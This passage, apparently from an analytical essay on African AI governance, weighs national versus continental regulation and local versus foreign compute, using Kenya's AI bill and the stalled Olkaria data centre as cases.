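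The shortage of qualified staff is another reason for countries to share experts. Under the Kenyan bill, the commissioner needed a master's degree, ten years in a relevant field such as AI governance or data protection, and ten years in management, according to Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026). Few people anywhere had ten years' experience of AI governance in 2026, so if all 55 countries looked for such a person, most would fail.

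The main argument for national rules is that countries can adopt them faster than the AU can bring a treaty into force. The Malabo Convention, the AU's treaty on cybersecurity and data protection, was adopted in 2014 but needed 15 ratifications and came into force only in 2023. An AI treaty that took nine years would regulate systems no longer in use. It would also come too late to deal with deepfakes of candidates in Kenya's August 2027 election, as would any continental agreement.

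National rules can also fit local conditions. The African Union notes that its members differ so widely in electricity, broadband, skills and data laws that it will have to tailor its support. A single text for all members would probably be too demanding for some countries or too vague to be much use to the others.

Kenya's experience in 2026 weakens the claim that national rules can be made quickly, because the country has neither an AI law nor a finished policy more than a year and a half after launching its strategy. But it also shows an advantage of working nationally. Senators moved to stop the bill within about eight months over what they took to be a serious fault. Fixing the same fault in a treaty would have required dozens of governments to agree.

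Much of the disagreement goes away if countries share some parts of regulation and keep others national. In its strategy, the AU proposes model laws that governments can adapt, which is quicker than a treaty and can still lead to similar rules. The best parts to share are those where duplication wastes the most effort, such as document formats and technical test results. Uganda could accept a Kenyan report on a credit-scoring tool's data security, then check for itself whether the tool treats Ugandan borrowers fairly. Penalties and enforcement could stay national. This would do little about foreign companies that refuse to cooperate, so African governments would still need to deal with them together.

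### Local computing or foreign partners

AI sovereignty means a country's or region's control over the data, computing power, skills and rules that its use of AI depends on. Nobody in the African debate opposes having some of it, but people disagree about how much to pay for it and whether foreign companies can help provide it.

Those who want local compute and models point out that whoever owns the machines can switch them off or raise the price. The American export controls of June 2026, which cut off two leading models, show that customers can lose access even when neither they nor the supplier want that. A country with its own servers and its own copy of a model could have carried on. It could also train models on its own languages without waiting for a company in California to do it.

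Supporters of partnership counter that buying chips leaves less money for teachers and nurses, and that chips age quickly. Renting from a company that already has the equipment and engineers gets tools to users sooner. Local ownership also provides less independence than it seems to, because a publicly owned data centre in Kenya would still run on imported chips.

The biggest test so far is a data centre at Olkaria, a geothermal field about 100 kilometres northwest of Nairobi. Microsoft and G42, an AI company from the United Arab Emirates, agreed to invest $1 billion in it, and President William Ruto announced the plan on a state visit to Washington in May 2024. The centre was due to open in May 2026, but that month the project was unlikely to go ahead, according to Semafor's *Energy shortfall 'problem' scuppers Kenya's $1B Microsoft data center* (2026).

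Ruto blamed the stalled project on a lack of electricity. He said he had learned that one data centre needed 1,000 megawatts when Kenya had 3,000, and that "we would need to shut off power for half the country" to run it (Tech Labari, *Kenya's $1 Billion Data Center Project Stalls*). The other explanation is that Microsoft wanted Kenya to guarantee that public bodies would buy a set amount of computing capacity every year, and the government would not commit to as much as the company asked, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in The Next Web's *Microsoft-G42 Kenya data centre stalls over government offtake demands*.

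Both explanations may be true, but the dispute over guaranteed sales explains more. The site's eventual 1,000 megawatts would be a third of Kenya's 3,000, not half. Press reports in 2024 put the first phase at about 100 megawatts, which Kenya could plausibly have supplied, whereas a dispute over sales would have held up even that smaller phase. The project has not been officially cancelled. PC Gamer's *We would need to shut off power for half the country* quotes John Tanui, the senior civil servant at the information ministry, as saying that the plans were "not failed or withdrawn" and that their scale needed more work.

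For supporters of local control, the guarantee matters most because Kenyan taxpayers would have carried the risk of unused capacity while foreign companies owned the building. Microsoft has also shown that it can leave. In October 2026 it shut its Africa Development Centre in Nairobi, according to Techweez, which also published Ngugi's articles. Yet a state-owned data centre of the same size would have needed the same electricity and customers. If ministries could not promise to use enough of Microsoft's servers, they would have left many of their own idle too, and the state would also have paid for the building.

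Global Voices' *From blooms to bytes* (2026) compares data centres with the greenhouses that already cover land around nearby Naivasha, and warns that exporters could gain again while local people, workers and the environment suffer. Rules on land, water and labour would address this, but sovereignty alone would not, since a Kenyan company could treat its neighbours just as badly.

The Olkaria case is therefore more instructive about size than about foreign partners. The start-ups that Ngugi describes adapt existing open-source tools, and a team adjusting a model for Swahili-speaking farmers needs a modest number of chips for a few days or weeks. Kenya could pay for that, or share the cost with its neighbours, and would not need a thousand megawatts of power. Kenya would not become a developer of leading models this way, but the Olkaria project would not have made it one either, since it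 was meant to sell cloud services to governments and businesses.

Rotich is not known to have commented publicly on the project. In 2014 she complained that most modems were designed for societies with "ubiquitous electricity", and she hoped that cloud technology could make it easier to work across African borders. A 2015 biography lists her as a member of the advisory council of 4Afrika, Microsoft's programme for Africa. She was evidently willing to work with a large foreign firm at the time, but this doesn't show what terms she would want Kenya to accept.

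### Does Kenya speak for Africa?

Kenya is unusually visible in international AI policy. In 2024 it was the only African founding member of an international network of AI safety institutes. Its technology envoy, Philip Thigo, sat on an earlier UN advisory body on AI. Nairobi hosted an AI forum in February 2026 and the Africa Forward summit with France that May. These roles give Kenyan diplomats chances to raise problems that their neighbours share, such as weak data or having no one to test AI models.

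No other government has authorised Kenya to speak for it. Under the AU strategy, the AU Commission should lead Africa's participation in global debates after member states have agreed on a position. In a small group where Kenya is the only African member, the other members may well treat Kenya's view as Africa's, even though countries such as Senegal and Egypt had no part in forming it.

The evidence that Kenya competes with its neighbours is stronger. Its strategy aims for regional leadership, while Rwanda's policy, as the African Union summarises it, is to become "Africa's AI lab". Rwanda hosted the 2025 summit and will have the first of the clinics from the Gates Foundation and OpenAI. Kenya arranged the Olkaria project with the US government and two companies, and no regional body chose the site. Neighbouring countries might still have gained from it, because a data centre in Kenya is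 closer to Kampala than one in Europe.

Kenya can compete for investment and also speak for the region, but the two aims conflict when the best site for a shared project is in another country. Ethiopia, for example, opened a dam in 2025 with a capacity of more than 5,000 megawatts, and Kenya already buys electricity from it. A shared East African data centre might be cheaper to run there. Kenyan researchers would get computing time, but the building, the jobs and most of the prestige would go to Ethiopia. Kenya's support for such a plan would be good evidence that it puts the region first, but there is no sign that anyone has proposed one.
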